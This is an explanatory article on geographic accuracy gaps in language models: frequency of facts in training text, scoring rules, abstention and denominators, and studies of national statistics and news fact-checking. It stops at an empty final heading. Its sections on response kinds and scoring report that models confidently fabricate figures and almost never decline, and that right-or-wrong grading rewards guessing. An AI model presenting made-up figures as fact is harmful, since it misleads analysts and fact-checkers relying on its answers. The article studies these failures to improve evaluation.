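# Geographic gaps in language model accuracy: Global North and Global South questions, and how to test the gap in each subject area

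## Questions about countries, and what a geographic gap is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer factual questions about some countries more accurately than questions about others. A geographic gap is a difference in accuracy between questions about two groups of countries. Researchers usually compare the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, with the Global South, roughly the poorer ones. Most find more errors on questions about the South, but some find no difference or more errors on questions about the North.

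One way to look for a geographic gap is to ask a model the same question about two countries, changing only the name. For example, what was the under-five mortality rate in Norway in 2020, and what was it in Chad? This rate is the number of children, out of every 1,000 born alive, who die before their fifth birthday, and international agencies estimate it for nearly every country. If the model gets Norway right and Chad wrong, that is only weak evidence of a gap, because a single pair can easily come out that way by luck.

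### How a model answers from memory

Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Retaining facts helps with prediction. A model that has retained "Oslo", for example, can continue "The capital of Norway is" much more easily. After training, only the parameters remain, so the model has no table of countries in which to look up the rate. When a user asks about Norway, it builds its answer token by token, using the probabilities that the parameters assign to each possible continuation. Many products now let a model search the web before it answers, which is called retrieval. The figure can then come from a document instead of the parameters.

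*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rarely mentioned facts, describes how facts that appear rarely in the training text have less effect on a model's parameters. Each appearance of a fact shifts the parameters slightly towards reproducing it, and the expected size of the shift is proportional to how often the fact appears. A figure that appears on thousands of pages is reinforced steadily, while one that appears on only three pages produces a few scattered shifts that later training on other text can overwrite.

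Another problem is that training rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true, while a user wants the true answer. For Chad, a model can reduce its prediction error quite a lot by learning that child mortality is high across the Sahel and producing a number typical of the region. That number looks reasonable, but it isn't Chad's actual rate.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out a simplified version of the problem mathematically. They begin with a task that is easier than answering, namely deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any trained model can do this too, if one accepts every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Mix valid statements and random plausible errors half and half, and let m be the share that the model sorts wrongly. The rate at which the same model generates errors is then at least

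2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are (usually a small quantity after the first stage of training). Their standard example is birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| nearly vanishes, and if the model cannot tell right dates from wrong ones, m is close to one half and the bound is close to 1. They also derive a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

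A mortality rate is easier to estimate from related facts than a birthday is. Chad's rate for 2019 is close to its rate for 2020, and its neighbours' rates fall in the same broad range, so a model may give a value close to the right one without having memorised it. The scoring rule determines whether a close value counts as correct.

Measuring the effect of frequency directly requires access to a model's training text, which the large commercial developers do not publish. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) instead uses nanochat, a family of small models trained on about 97 million openly available web documents. For each test question, the researchers searched for documents that actually answer it, then compared accuracy by the number of such documents. Models with around two billion parameters, answering from memory, were more than twice as accurate on questions with 51 or more answering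 documents as on questions with one to five. The smallest models showed no such rise, apparently because they had too little capacity to memorise much. When the two-billion-parameter models were given a passage containing the answer, their accuracy on one question set rose from 20–25% to 47–52%, and frequency still mattered, but less. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall across languages.

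When a large model gets Chad's figure wrong, it has often stored the figure but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer bare questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering added about 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the recall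 gap but did not close it.

If countries behave like Wikipedia pages in this respect, a model's accuracy gap between Norway and Chad could be wide when it answers immediately and narrower when it reasons first. This extrapolates from the work of Calderon and colleagues, who sorted facts by page views, did not break them down by country, and deliberately chose facts that do not change over time. Annual statistics seem harder, because the right figure is one of many similar figures for different years.

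Facts about Chad are almost certainly rarer in training text than facts about Norway, although good counts are scarce. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) adds region labels to a large open training collection of 30.9 billion documents. About 20.5 million English documents are labelled as coming from Middle Africa, the United Nations region that includes Chad. British English has 1.33 billion, about 65 times as many. But the labels are based on web addresses rather than page content, so a London newspaper's article on Chad would count as British, and 74% of documents have no label. The ratio is therefore only a hint about the size of the imbalance.

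Errors on simple facts fit the same pattern. In *RULEBREAKERS* (2024), the capitals that models most often missed included Gitega in Burundi, Bissau in Guinea-Bissau, Maseru in Lesotho and Funafuti in Tuvalu. Models rarely missed Madrid, Tokyo or New Delhi, even though India belongs to the Global South on almost any definition.

### The country in the question, the language, and the person asking

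"Models do worse on Africa" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together:

- The question concerns an African country. This is the region of the question, and it is what "geographic gap" means here.
- The question is in an African language, whatever it concerns.
- The person asking lives in Africa, or the model has some reason to think so.

Our two questions differ only in the region they ask about. Both are in English, and the same person could ask both. One could instead test the effect of language by asking the same question about Chad in French, Arabic and English, or test the effect of the user's location by keeping the question the same and telling the model that the user is writing from N'Djamena.

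The language of a question should be treated separately from the country it asks about, because text in some languages is very scarce. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a web collection covering languages other than English. If a test asked about Norway in English and about Chad in Chadian Arabic, both the country and the language could lower accuracy on Chad, and the result would not show how much each contributed. *NaijaFacts* (2026) avoids this problem by asking about each country in each language, and finds lower accuracy on Nigeria than on Britain and the United States in all five languages it tests.

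Accuracy may also depend on the country of the person asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024; presented at AAAI in January 2026) placed short user biographies before English questions about science and common misconceptions. Among biographies of highly educated users, Claude 3 Opus did significantly worse when the biography pointed to Iran, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed essentially no differences between users from the United States, Iran and China. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is a reason to check for such an effect in current systems, but poor evidence of its size there.

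None of those questions was about Iran. A model could give Iranian users worse answers about photosynthesis without having a geographic gap. It could also have a large gap and still serve Iranian and American users equally well.

### Which countries are North and which are South

The terms Global North and Global South loosely divide countries into richer and poorer groups. The groups don't follow the equator. Australia and New Zealand usually count as North, and India, which lies entirely north of the equator, as South. No authority maintains a list that everyone uses, so each research team decides which countries belong in each group.

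In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) had models judge 600 news statements, 100 from each of six world regions. They place North America, Europe and all of Asia-Pacific in the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East in the Global South. They acknowledge that Asia-Pacific contains both Northern and Southern countries.

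*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2025) divides the world differently. It tests trajectory recovery, in which a model receives a GPS track with a stretch missing and a description of the surrounding roads, and has to fill in the route. Its North consists of Europe, North America and Southeast Asia, and its South consists of Africa, the Middle East, Oceania, South America and South Asia. This puts Sydney and Melbourne in the South and Cambodia and Vietnam in the North. The dataset also has tracks from East Asia and Central Asia, which the comparison leaves out.

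Truong and colleagues conclude that the seven models they tested do consistently worse on the South, with differences of up to 50% between Africa and North America for some models. This is hard to compare with other North–South results because the models were given the road network, so the task tests something other than recall, and because moving Sydney to the North and Cambodia to the South would change both averages by an unknown amount. The regional scores can also depend on very little data. GPT-4.1 did abnormally well on South Asia, which they trace mostly to hiking trails in Bhutan, but the test set has only three tracks from Bhutan.

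The World Bank offers a finer alternative. It sorts economies into seven geographic regions and, separately, into four income groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high) by national income per person. It revises the income groups every year. The table shows where each scheme would put five countries.

| Country | Coelho and colleagues | Truong and colleagues | World Bank region | World Bank income group |
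|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | North | North | Europe and Central Asia | High |
| Chad | South | South | Sub-Saharan Africa | Low |
| Australia | North | South | East Asia and Pacific | High |
| Cambodia | North | North | East Asia and Pacific | Lower-middle |
| Japan | North | Neither | East Asia and Pacific | High |

Norway and Chad are convenient examples because they are easy to classify, but that makes them somewhat misleading as a guide to other countries. Australia and Cambodia are harder to classify, as is Qatar, which is very rich but sits in a region that both studies assign to the South. A researcher who records each country's World Bank region and income group can still report a North–South figure, and readers who would draw the line elsewhere can regroup the results. However, each of these smaller groups contains fewer countries and questions.

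### The accuracy gap and its sign

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The accuracy gap is

accuracy gap = accuracy on Global North questions − accuracy on Global South questions

in percentage points. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about northern countries correctly and 65 of 100 about southern ones. The gap is 80 − 65 = +15 points. A positive gap means the model does better on the North, a negative gap means it does better on the South, and zero means equal accuracy.

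Papers report the gap in different ways, which can confuse readers. If a model answers 80% of North questions and 65% of South questions correctly, the gap is 15 percentage points. Some papers report error rates instead, and subtracting those in the same order flips the sign, since 20% minus 35% is −15 points. Others report the relative difference. The fall from 80% to 65% is nearly 19 percent, and "a 19% gap" sounds larger than "a 15-point gap" though both describe the same results.

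One can also calculate the gap within a subject area, which is a group of test questions on one topic. For example, a question about child mortality belongs to health, and one about the minimum notice period for dismissing an employee belongs to law. If a model has a gap of 5 points in health and 25 in law, its overall gap depends partly on how many questions the test has in each area.

### Who is affected

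A gap matters when someone relies on the answers. A policy analyst might ask a model to fill in a table of child mortality for thirty countries. The European rows may be right and the Sahelian rows wrong, with nothing in the table to show the difference. Even an analyst in Oslo is exposed to the gap, because it depends on which countries are in the table. Any ranking or budget based on the table will then include the errors, which mostly affect the countries the money was meant for.

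Models that fact-checkers use to screen claims may also be less accurate on Kenyan statements than on American ones. Coelho and colleagues point out that regions with lower digital literacy are often more susceptible to misinformation, and that reliable fact-checking resources may be scarce there, so a wrong verdict is less likely to be corrected.

A geographic gap in accuracy affects users through the questions they ask. People in Chad presumably ask about Chadian law, clinics and schools far more often than people in Norway do, so they would get more wrong answers, even from a model that gives every user the same answer to the same question.

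## What counts as an accurate answer

Researchers score a model's answer against a reference value, which is a recorded answer that usually comes from an official source. Suppose the reference value for under-five mortality in Chad is 100 deaths per 1,000 live births, and a model answers 108. Whether 108 is correct depends on the scoring rule. The table applies three common rules to several possible answers.

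| Model's answer | Exact match | Within 10% | Absolute relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Right | Right | 0 |
| About a hundred | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| 108 | Wrong | Right | 0.07 |
| 85 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.90 |
| I don't know | Wrong | Wrong or left out | Left out |

### Rules for scoring one answer

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same as the reference answer, apart from trivial formatting. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared it with human judgments of 141 answers to open-ended questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two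 wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, and in other cases the list of reference answers was incomplete or partly wrong.

A tolerance band accepts any number within a set range of the reference value. This suits national statistics, because official bodies often publish slightly different figures for the same thing. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, used a band of plus or minus 10% to score four downloadable models on national statistics about AI. A band hides the size of an error. If the reference value is 100, for example, answers of 85 and 1,000 are marked equally wrong. A wide enough band would also credit a model that only gives a typical figure for the region. And a percentage band treats small counts differently from large ones, which can affect whether the Global North or the Global South scores higher.

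Absolute relative error has no cut-off. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, used it to score answers about World Bank statistics:

absolute relative error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

where a is the model's answer and b is the reference value. Dividing by the larger of the two keeps the result between 0 and 1, provided neither number is negative and at least one is above zero. Answers of 50 and 200 both score 0.5 against a reference value of 100, because each is off by a factor of two. Very large errors bunch up near 1: a tenfold miss scores 0.9 and a hundredfold miss 0.99. Percentages can behave oddly. Answering 4% when unemployment is 2% scores 0.5, while answering 96% when electricity access is 98% scores 0.02, although both answers are two points off.

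The mean of these errors can also be misleading. A mean of 0.3 could come from a model that is 30% too low on every question, or from one that is exactly right on two-thirds of them and off by a factor of ten on the rest. The median error would be 0.3 for the first model and 0 for the second. Moayeri and colleagues report medians as well as means, partly because their software sometimes extracted the wrong number from a reply. In manual checks, it had extracted the right number from 98.7% of a general sample of replies, but from only 93.7% of replies with very high errors.

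Fact-checking tests usually ask a model to judge a claim rather than give a number. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) sorted replies into "true", "false" and "other", and put hedged verdicts such as "likely true" in "other". If half the claims are true, a model that guesses will be right about half the time. A score of 60% on verdicts can therefore reflect much less knowledge than 60% on mortality rates.

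### Grading by another model

Many researchers now give a second language model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and have it grade the reply. This deals with paraphrases, but the standard is often loose. *NaijaFacts* uses Claude Opus 5 as the grader and tells it to accept numbers that are "the same or very close", with examples such as 89% for 88.9%, but sets no numerical limit. The grader would probably reject 108 for 100, but the instructions don't make this certain. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the eight models tested, and the team left checks by human graders to future work.

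Where researchers have made such checks, agreement is fairly high. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90–93% of answers from four models. But most of the disagreements may be in the same direction. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal questions, agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. The tested model's accuracy was therefore 62.1% according to the grader and 72.0% according to the human raters.

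A grader that is too strict changes the accuracy gap only if it lowers one region's score more than the other's. Incomplete reference answers could cause this. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that their annotators judged factually correct but the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong. Graders given only the reference answers scored these at about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while graders also given retrieved facts scored them at 0.65 to 0.78. If reference answers for southern countries are less complete, a grader that relies on them alone will reject more correct answers about the South and exaggerate the gap. A researcher can check for this by having people regrade a sample from each region and comparing the grader's errors in the two samples.

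### Five kinds of response

A right-or-wrong score puts every response that is not right into one group. Hung instead sorts responses into five kinds. For the question about Chad, they might look like this:

- Correct value: "104", which is within 10% of the reference value.
- Fabrication: "62", with no sign of doubt.
- Honest refusal: "I don't know the figure for Chad in 2020."
- Vague description: "Child mortality in Chad is among the highest in the world."
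- Answer about the wrong thing: the rate for Niger, or Chad's rate for 2010.

Right-or-wrong scoring gives the last four answers zero. But an analyst filling in a table of countries would know to look up the missing value after "I don't know", and would enter "62" without noticing that it was wrong.

Of the 35,880 responses that Hung collected, 27.4% were correct values and 71.8% were fabrications. Vague descriptions and answers about the wrong thing made up about half a percent each, and honest refusals less than 0.1%. The basic question asked for a number "if the information is available to you", which allowed the models to decline, but they almost never did.

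"Fabrication" is a rather harsh label for some of these responses. Hung's automatic, rule-based classifier counts any number outside the band as a fabrication, so it puts 89 in the same category as 1,000. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a "partially correct" category for near misses. When the reference answer is 24.8, for example, it counts "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

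Models abstain far more often in other tests. In a test of factual recall in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the share of questions not attempted ranged from 1.4% for Gemini 3 Pro to 67.6% for GPT-5 mini. With differences this large, how abstentions are counted can easily decide which model looks better.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a third grade, "not attempted", so that researchers could see how often a model declines and how often it is wrong.

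One can also subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, telling the model what it is, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering and zero from abstaining. The first is larger exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 an error costs one point, and with t = 0.9 it costs nine. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to longer answers: leaving out a required fact scores zero, while contradicting it scores below zero.

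### How the denominator can change the sign of the gap

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about northern countries and 100 about southern ones. It answers 90 of the northern questions, 63 of them correctly, and 40 of the southern questions, 32 correctly. It replies "I don't know" to the rest. For simplicity, this example counts every wrong answer as a fabrication.

| Measure | North | South | North minus South |
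|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 90% | 40% | +50 points |
| Right, out of all questions | 63/100 = 63% | 32/100 = 32% | +31 points |
| Right, out of answered questions | 63/90 = 70% | 32/40 = 80% | −10 points |
| Right or abstained, out of all questions | 73% | 92% | −19 points |
| Fabrications per 100 questions | 27 | 8 | +19 |

The model does much better on the North when all questions are counted, but better on the South when only answered questions are counted. Someone who asks about a southern country is about half as likely to get the right answer as someone who asks about a northern one, but any answer they get is more likely to be right, and they see fewer than a third as many fabrications.

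The 80% doesn't show that the model knows more about the South, because it may have answered only the 40 southern questions it found easiest while attempting nearly every question about the North. Making it answer every question would test this. To close the 31-point gap, it would have to get 62% of the skipped questions right in each region (31 divided by the 50 more questions it skipped about the South than about the North), which seems unlikely for questions it had chosen to skip.

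Penalties for wrong answers can also reverse the gap. Jackson and colleagues use an index that deducts one point per error, which gives 63 − 27 = 36 for the North and 32 − 8 = 24 for the South. With three points per error, the penalty for t = 0.75, the North gets −18 and the South +8, so the model would score higher on the North by answering "I don't know" to every question. The two regions tie at a penalty of about 1.6 points. Which region scores higher therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

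This also happens with real data. In the FACTS recall test, o3 scored higher than GPT-5 over all questions (57.0% to 55.7%) but lower over attempted ones (58.2% to 64.3%), because GPT-5 declined far more often. Qazi and colleagues found something similar between regions. GPT-4o gave firm verdicts on 509 of 1,000 northern claims but 224 of 1,000 southern ones. Its firm verdicts were slightly less accurate on southern claims, though the difference could be due to chance, yet it scored higher on southern claims when abstentions counted as acceptable.

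Published studies often use different denominators to calculate the gap. *NaijaFacts* counts refusals and empty replies as wrong. Moayeri and colleagues obtained a usable number from 88.9% of replies and calculated errors from those alone. If a model abstains more often on questions about one region, these two methods can produce quite different gaps for the same model.

### Points, ratios and odds ratios

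Even after the denominator is settled, which of two gaps is larger can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. For example, accuracy might be 95% on North questions and 90% on South questions in one subject area, and 55% and 50% in a harder one. Both gaps are 5 points, but their ratios differ.

| North and South accuracy | Gap in points | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of error rates (South to North) | Odds ratio |
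|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 5 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 55% and 50% | 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.22 |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. They are 95/5 = 19 at 95% accuracy and 90/10 = 9 at 90%, so the odds ratio is 19/9 = 2.11. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The two gaps are equal in percentage points. The ratio of accuracies makes the gap in the harder area look slightly larger, while the odds ratio makes the gap in the easier area look much larger.

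Odds ratios are useful when subject areas differ in difficulty, because gaps in points have little room to grow when accuracy is close to 100%. They are also what logistic regression, the usual statistical model for right and wrong answers, produces. Unfortunately, people often misread them as ratios of percentages. Hung found that asking how a country compared with its regional average, instead of simply asking for the number, lowered the fabrication rate from 75.9% to 67.0%. That is a fall of 8.9 points, or 12%. The regression gave an odds ratio of 0.59, which Hung correctly describes as a 41% reduction in the odds. A reader who took this to mean 41% fewer fabrications would overstate the effect more than threefold. (The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.64. The regression also adjusts for country, model, year and topic.)

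The right measure depends on what one wants to know:

- How often will the model supply the right figure? Use accuracy over all questions, with the gap in points.
- How far can a user trust an answer the model has given? Use accuracy over answered questions, and report the share answered beside it.
- How many false figures will end up in a table? Use fabrications per 100 questions.
- How far off are the numbers? Use the median absolute relative error, and say how many replies it leaves out.
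- How much more often will a user run into errors on southern countries? Use the ratio of error rates.
- Is the gap larger in law than in health? Report both the gap in points and the odds ratio, since they can disagree.

An analyst should choose the measure before looking at the data. In the worked example, the same 200 responses give a gap of +31 or −10 points depending on the measure, and an analyst who chooses afterwards can easily settle on the expected figure without meaning to deceive anyone. The choice should cover the tolerance band, the denominator, any penalty for errors, and the wording that counts as an abstention. For one model in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the rule for recognising abstentions accounted for 0.273 of a 0.309 difference between two scores. Feng and colleagues guarded against after-the-fact choices by fixing their protocol before they drew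 the final test answers, and by sealing their analysis code before annotators labelled those answers. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and unanswered questions for each region also helps, because readers who prefer another measure can then calculate it.

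## Studies in which models do worse on the Global South

The studies that find lower accuracy on the Global South, unlike Hung's, mostly use one of two designs. Some ask the same question about every country. Others collect different claims from each region and have a model judge whether they are true. The second design is closer to a fact-checker's work, but the claims from one region may be harder to judge than those from another.

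### National statistics

WorldBench, which Moayeri and colleagues built from World Bank data, is the best-known test with questions about individual countries. It covers 11 statistics, including population, GDP, unemployment, maternal mortality and women's share of seats in parliament. Each statistic has reference values for 202 countries on average, which makes 2,225 questions in all. The team tested 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, the first Gemini and several versions of Llama 2. All are now obsolete, so the results are best treated as historical. But later papers still cite them as evidence of a geographic gap, so it matters whether they are reliable.

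Before each question, the model received a worked example about Switzerland and an instruction to reply with only a number. The reference value was the average of the World Bank's figures for 2020 to 2022. The table gives the mean absolute relative error, where 0 is a perfect answer and 1 is the worst possible.

| Group of countries | Mean error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
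| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

Errors were about 1.5 times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa as for North America, and about 1.4 times as large for low-income countries as for high-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors are all high-income, with 13 of them in Europe, while the 15 with the highest errors are all low-income.

The North American figure depends on very few questions. The World Bank's North America region contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, so 11 statistics give at most 33 questions per model. A third of them concern Bermuda, an island territory of about 64,000 people, which Moayeri and colleagues name as an outlier that raises the region's mean error. Medians are less sensitive to outliers. Among the models other than GPT-4, the median error was 0.19 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa,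 a ratio of about 2.4.

Europe and Central Asia is a safer comparison because it has more than fifty economies. Its mean error was almost the same as North America's, so the gap with Sub-Saharan Africa doesn't depend on North America's three countries. East Asia and Pacific was also often among the regions with the highest errors. Some studies count Asia-Pacific as part of the North, which complicates a North–South comparison.

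The pattern was similar for most of the individual statistics. Mean error was above 0.3 for nine of the 11, and regions usually differed more than income groups did. Carbon dioxide emissions, renewable energy and unemployment seem to have contributed most to the gaps. Some of the error comes from the reference values, because a question that names no year has more than one reasonable answer. Unemployment figures for single years differed from the three-year average by about 9%, compared with 2% for population.

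Even if countries are grouped at random, some groups will have higher error than others. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues also sorted countries randomly into seven groups, to match the number of regions, and into four, to match the number of income levels. They averaged the gap between the highest and lowest group errors over ten random sortings. For nearly every model and statistic, the gap between actual regions or income levels was far larger than this average.

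This is encouraging, but ten random sortings are too few to rule out luck. Even if the real groups differed more than all ten random ones, that would happen by luck one time in 11. The comparison may also make it too easy for regions to appear to differ more than random groups. If the seven random groups were of roughly equal size, each had about 29 countries, so their averages would vary much less by chance than the average for a region of three countries. This problem hardly affects the income groups, which are all reasonably large. The high-income group had the lowest error for 19 of the 20 models, and the low-income group had the highest for 18. But models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so these results are much weaker evidence than 20 independent confirmations would be.

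A country's population and GDP were weak predictors of model error on questions about it, with correlations of −0.14 and −0.19. Correlations were somewhat stronger for measures of poverty: −0.40 for GDP per employed person, −0.35 for access to electricity and 0.38 for maternal mortality. Model error therefore seems to have been more closely related to a country's poverty than to its size, although even the strongest correlation leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

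The worked example had a surprisingly large effect. The team repeated the test on the open models, replacing Switzerland with Colombia and then Mali.

| Country in the worked example | Error, high income | Error, low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.382 | 0.537 | 0.155 |
| Colombia | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.129 |
| Mali | 0.412 | 0.479 | 0.067 |

Moayeri and colleagues describe the change with Mali as slight, but the difference between income groups fell by more than half. Sub-Saharan Africa also no longer had the largest error, at 0.466 compared with 0.472 for East Asia and Pacific and 0.482 for the Middle East and North Africa. One plausible explanation is that these models, most of them small, stayed close to the number in the example when they didn't know the answer, which would produce large errors for Chad when the example was Swiss and for Norway when it was Malian.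 Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the prompt, but not all of it, since low-income countries still had larger errors when the example favoured them.

The error figures also exclude the 11.1% of replies that yielded no number. The team checked 450 of these by hand and found that 85% contained no usable answer, because the model had declined, produced gibberish or written nothing. The paper doesn't break these replies down by region. If they were more common for poor countries, the published figures understate the disadvantage for someone asking about a country like Chad.

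### News claims

Each news claim concerns its own events, so a test of news can't ask the same question about every country. For *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) collected 600 short statements from six world regions. Half are false statements that the news agency AFP had debunked, and half are true statements from leading newspapers in each region. The team asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label each statement "true", "false" or "unclear", and counted "unclear" as wrong.

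On the 300 statements from before the models' training cutoff, average accuracy was 79.3% for the North and 65.3% for the South, a gap of 14 points. Accuracy was 86% for North America and 58% for Africa. GPT-4's gap grew from about 13 points in the March 2023 version to 16 in the June version, as its accuracy on Africa fell from 64% to 48%. The comparison included only 50 African statements, so that fall amounts to eight statements. The June version also labelled 42 true statements "unclear", up from nine in March, which accounts for much of its overall decline in accuracy.

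Coelho and colleagues reused the dataset a year later, replacing 48 statements, to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model judged every statement in three ways: from memory, with a tool for looking up Wikipedia pages, and with the correct news article in the prompt.

| Set-up | Model | North | South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | GPT-4o | 74.7% | 55.3% | +19 |
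| From memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 77.7% | +14 |
| From memory | Llama 3.3 | 89.0% | 75.3% | +14 |
| Wikipedia tool | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 23.3% | +19 |
| Wikipedia tool | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.0% | 34.0% | +29 |
| Wikipedia tool | Llama 3.3 | 88.3% | 72.0% | +16 |
| Correct article | GPT-4o | 99.7% | 97.7% | +2 |
| Correct article | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 98.3% | +1 |
| Correct article | Llama 3.3 | 99.7% | 98.3% | +1 |

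The paper's headline figure is that accuracy is 29.5% higher for the North. This is the average of the relative differences in all nine rows, not a gap in percentage points. For example, GPT-4o answering from memory has an accuracy of 74.7% for the North and 55.3% for the South, a relative difference of 35%. The average gap across the nine rows is about 13 percentage points.

The relative figure is so much larger mainly because accuracy is low everywhere in two rows. With the Wikipedia tool, Claude scores 63% against 34%, which is a gap of 29 points but a relative difference of 85%. The average also combines three very different situations. The mean gap is about 16 points when models answer from memory, 21 when they use Wikipedia, and just over 1 when they are given the correct article. The 16-point gap is the relevant one for a user who simply asks a model whether a claim is true.

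For GPT-4o, even that gap arises largely because the model labelled more southern than northern statements "unclear". Answering from memory, it missed 210 of the 600 statements, labelling 184 "unclear" and giving a wrong verdict on only 26. It missed 134 southern statements and 76 northern ones, a difference of 58. Even if all 26 wrong verdicts were on southern statements, "unclear" labels would still account for 32 of the 58.

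Llama 3.3, by contrast, used "unclear" only seven times, so nearly all of its 14-point gap consists of wrong verdicts. In 89 of its 100 wrong verdicts, it labelled a false statement true. A fact-checker in Nairobi using GPT-4o would have had many claims left to check by hand, while one using Llama would have had more false claims pass as true.

Africa and North America, the two extreme regions, account for much of the gap. Without them, the gap when models answer from memory shrinks to 13 points for GPT-4o and 6 for each of the other two models. Moving Asia-Pacific from the North to the South changes the gaps much less, to about 16, 14.5 and 14 points.

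These results are unlikely to be due to chance. With 300 statements on each side, the gap for a single model answering from memory has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points either way. However, the published regressions make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, the regression in *Global-Liar* treats five runs of the same statement as separate observations.

A more serious concern is that the statements from different regions may not be equally difficult. AFP's African rumours may be more obscure than its American ones. Nearly half of the false Latin American statements were translations from Spanish or Portuguese, because AFP had published too few suitable ones in English. These models did worse on this set of southern statements, but the study cannot separate the effect of the region from the difficulty of its rumours.

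Qazi and colleagues used a larger and more varied set of 5,000 claims in 47 languages, drawn from 174 fact-checking organisations. They tested nine models, from the small Llama 2 7B to OpenAI's o1-preview. Two annotators assigned each claim to the North or the South based on any place it mentioned or, if it mentioned none, the home country of the organisation that checked it. They set aside 663 claims, such as general scientific facts, that belonged to neither region. The comparison used 1,000 claims from each region, half true and half false.

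Most models gave firm verdicts less often on southern claims, and those verdicts were less often right. Accuracy on firm verdicts was 6.2 to 12.1% lower for Mixtral, o1-preview and the three versions of Llama 2. GPT-4o's 3.9% drop could be due to chance. The share of claims given a firm verdict was 22.0 to 28.4% lower for most of the larger models, but only about 12% lower for o1-preview and the two smallest Llama 2 models.

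The paper reports these drops as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 509 firm verdicts per 1,000 claims to 224, which is a drop of about 28 points, or 56% in relative terms. Readers could therefore easily overstate the gap in Coelho and colleagues' study and understate the gap in this one.

Like GPT-4o in the earlier study, the larger GPT models responded to southern claims mostly by hesitating more. The small Llamas kept giving verdicts but made more mistakes. O1-preview, which reasons before it answers, lost fairly little accuracy or decisiveness. This suggests that reasoning may narrow the gap, but the evidence is weak because the test included only one such model.

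Language could explain part of the difference. In most tests, the team asked about each claim in the claim's own language, and southern claims are presumably less often in English. Firm verdicts were up to 4.3% less accurate on Portuguese and Hindi claims than on English ones. Coelho and colleagues avoid this problem by using English throughout, so the two studies together are more convincing than either alone.

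### Law, companies and other subjects

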